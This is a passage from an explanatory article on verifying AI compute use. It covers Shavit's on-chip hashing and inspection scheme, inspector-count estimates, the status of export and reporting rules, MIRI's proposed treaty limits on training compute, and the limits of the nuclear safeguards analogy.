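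Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and talk to staff. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today, since it needs people more than new technology. But inspectors see only what is in the data centre on the day they visit, so they would miss a training run that finished last month. No agency has enough staff to watch every site all the time.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way around both problems. It was the first detailed design for checking training runs after the fact, and the inspector never sees the developer's model or data. It works like this:

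1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the few factories that can make them.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It then calculates a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if any of the data changed. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a trusted server, while the developer keeps the copy.
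3. The developer saves a training record. This contains the data in the order the model received it, the settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. At first the inspector receives only hashes of the record.
4. The inspector picks chips at random from the directory, examines them for tampering and reads the stored hashes. The developer has to supply a matching training record for each one.
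5. The developer loads the real record onto a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster reruns a few stretches of the training, each time starting from one saved copy of the weights and checking that the result is close to the next.
6. Programs on the same cluster check the record against the rules, such as a limit on total operations or a ban on certain data. The inspector learns whether the developer passed.

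The scheme relies on the training data and settings almost completely determining the final weights. To fake a harmless-looking record, a developer would have to find one that produced the same millions of weights, without knowing which parts the inspector would test.

Rerunning a few stretches of training is much cheaper than repeating the whole run. The hypothetical model in the first section took 67 million GPU-hours to train. If its developer saved 1,000 copies of the weights during training and the inspector reran five of the intervals between them, the check would take about 335,000 GPU-hours and cost $0.5 million to $1 million.

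### How many chips to inspect

The inspector needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a share q of the chips took part, the number of random checks needed to find one with probability p is:

number of checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

A 90% chance of catching a run that used 1% of the chips requires 230 checks. Shavit assumes that each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, so about 5% of chips would have nothing stored after a month, which raises the number of checks to about 240.

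Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need. The calculation assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of catching any run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. This would take about 232,000 chip checks a year, or 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. That is slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

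The total computing power in this example equals about 30 million H100s, which the world probably reached in 2026. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to that total, so the estimate for a limit of 10^25 will soon be too low. The number falls in proportion as the limit rises, so 23 inspectors would be enough for 10^26. The 90% chance of detection applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. Catching runs just above the limit with the same probability would take about twice as many inspectors.

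### What exists three years later

No one has put the full scheme into practice. Shavit left open how to prove that a training record is genuine, and Ansari says the available methods still rely on rules of thumb rather than mathematical guarantees. Nobody has a system that works at frontier scale without slowing training too much. Many chips sold before the scheme began would lack the necessary security features.

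Reinforcement learning has made it harder to check how compute is used. Shavit suggested that developers submit a hash of their training data before a run begins, which would make it very difficult to fake a record afterwards. But reinforcement learning creates much of its data during the run, so developers can't hash the full dataset in advance. This was a minor issue for language models in 2023, but it now affects a large part of training.

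The supporting technology has advanced more. Recent chips can prove their identity and block unauthorised built-in software, and Nvidia's tracking tool is in use. The next table shows the progress of each kind of check as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Developers document and report on their largest models (EU, California) | law |
| US cloud providers identify foreign customers | revoked in January 2025 |
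| Licences for overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | in force since 19 November 2026 |
| Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips (Chip Security Act) | bill, in the defence package |
| Licences for remote access itself (Remote Access Security Act) | bill, passed only by the House |
| Tracking tool for neoclouds outside the US | Nvidia's own requirement, no start date |
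| Chips that limit their own use, and Shavit's scheme | designs only |
| International limits on training | proposals only |

The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, also deals with remote access. The White House added those provisions, according to The Korea Times, although in November it had not endorsed the bill.

### Proposals for international limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers think AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Four of them, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the US and China would lead. It has four main limits:

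- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs are free of both.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.

These limits are very strict. GPT-4 took 21 times as much compute as the treaty would allow, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, took about four times the limit. A university with a few hundred GPUs would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models.

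The limit on clusters helps enforce the ban on large training runs. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. A small unmonitored group of chips could therefore complete a run that should have had approval, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, because the on-chip mechanisms that could replace inspectors aren't ready. Police and intelligence agencies would find the chips, with help from supply-chain records, power data and whistleblowers. If an agency instead relied on Shavit's random checks, it would need about 2,300 inspectors to enforce a limit of 10^24, on the assumptions above.

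The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, since otherwise models could keep improving below the limit. This is probably the hardest part to enforce. A researcher can work out a better training method with a few chips or none, so inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers. Many scientists would also find this restriction the most objectionable part of the treaty.

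Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up America's lead and many benefits of AI, might expose sensitive information, and currently has no political support. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse and a US pause alone might gain only about six months. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely would be unlikely to agree to limits this low.

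*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a more flexible system in which hardware would report its use directly to an international agency as well as to its owner. The agency and its member countries would agree on limits, and the countries would make them legally binding. The agency could then lower the limits as algorithms improved. This would address the problem of outdated thresholds in current laws, but it depends on metering hardware that nobody has built and requires countries to accept limits that the agency could later tighten.

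### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Both proposals borrow from nuclear inspection. Shavit does too, and points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The IAEA lets countries have power stations while checking that they aren't making bombs. It keeps accounts of nuclear material, visits sites, installs cameras and tests the surroundings for traces. A chip directory would resemble the accounts, and monitoring a data centre's power would roughly correspond to the tests. Baker, whom Ansari cites, argues that with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty would be no harder than the checks already carried out for nuclear arms control.

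The comparison with uranium fails partly because a finished model is easy to copy, and partly because compute is harder to detect. Border guards can detect uranium by its radioactivity, while a GPU looks like any other electronics. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards, but a computation leaves no trace unless the chip has recorded it, so Shavit's scheme needs the stored hashes.

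The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, whereas an AI agency would have to keep revising its compute limits as algorithms improve, and its members could argue over the limits again each time. Countries took decades to build the nuclear safeguards system, and they may have less time to build one for AI.

### Objections and replies

Besides the risk to trade secrets, sending European customers' cloud records to the US raises legal problems. Shavit's trusted cluster protects secrets much better than cloud reporting. But the two sides would have to agree on hardware that neither could have tampered with, and the US and China seem unlikely to do so quickly.

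The mechanisms could also have security flaws. Intel built a protected environment called SGX into its processors, and researchers repeatedly found serious weaknesses in it. Ansari replies that a mechanism doesn't need to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and leaves evidence if a government interferes with its own chips. That seems good enough for a reporting rule. It is less reassuring for a treaty like MIRI's, whose supporters think a single forbidden model could be fatal, because inspectors might find the evidence too late. A mechanism that only records use at least avoids the danger of hackers switching chips off.

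A government can order inspections on its own territory but needs consent to inspect elsewhere. The US partly avoids this problem by attaching conditions to the chips it exports. Its authority over remote access may need strengthening, and TechRadar reports that Nvidia supports legislation to formally authorise the November restrictions. Ansari warns governments against passing laws that depend on technology nobody has built yet, because unenforceable laws damage a regulator's credibility.

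Costs vary widely between methods. Location checks are cheap, while Shavit's scheme slows training a little and requires storage, staff and trusted clusters. Shavit thinks companies would accept a 1% increase in their compute costs much more easily than a 20% increase. Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so 1% would add about $100 million a quarter and 20% about $2 billion. Nobody knows where in this range a working system would fall.

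Checking how compute is used is harder for inference than for training. A training run occupies one large group of chips for months, while inference consists of billions of short requests from people and programs, which can be spread across many data centres. Logs of those requests also contain what individual users asked, so monitoring them intrudes more on privacy than counting a lab's GPU-hours.

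*Beyond Training*, also by Ansari, rates 20 ways of governing inference and finds that the technical basis for 15 is already in commercial use. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and was slightly more cautious about the other two. However, the favourable ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that its users aren't especially skilled. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable government running the models itself, and controls on commercial services don't affect people who run open models on their own computers.

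A government might also be able to use Shavit's stored hashes to identify which model a chip was running, without recording any requests. It would still have to rely on the company that served the model to find out what people used it for.
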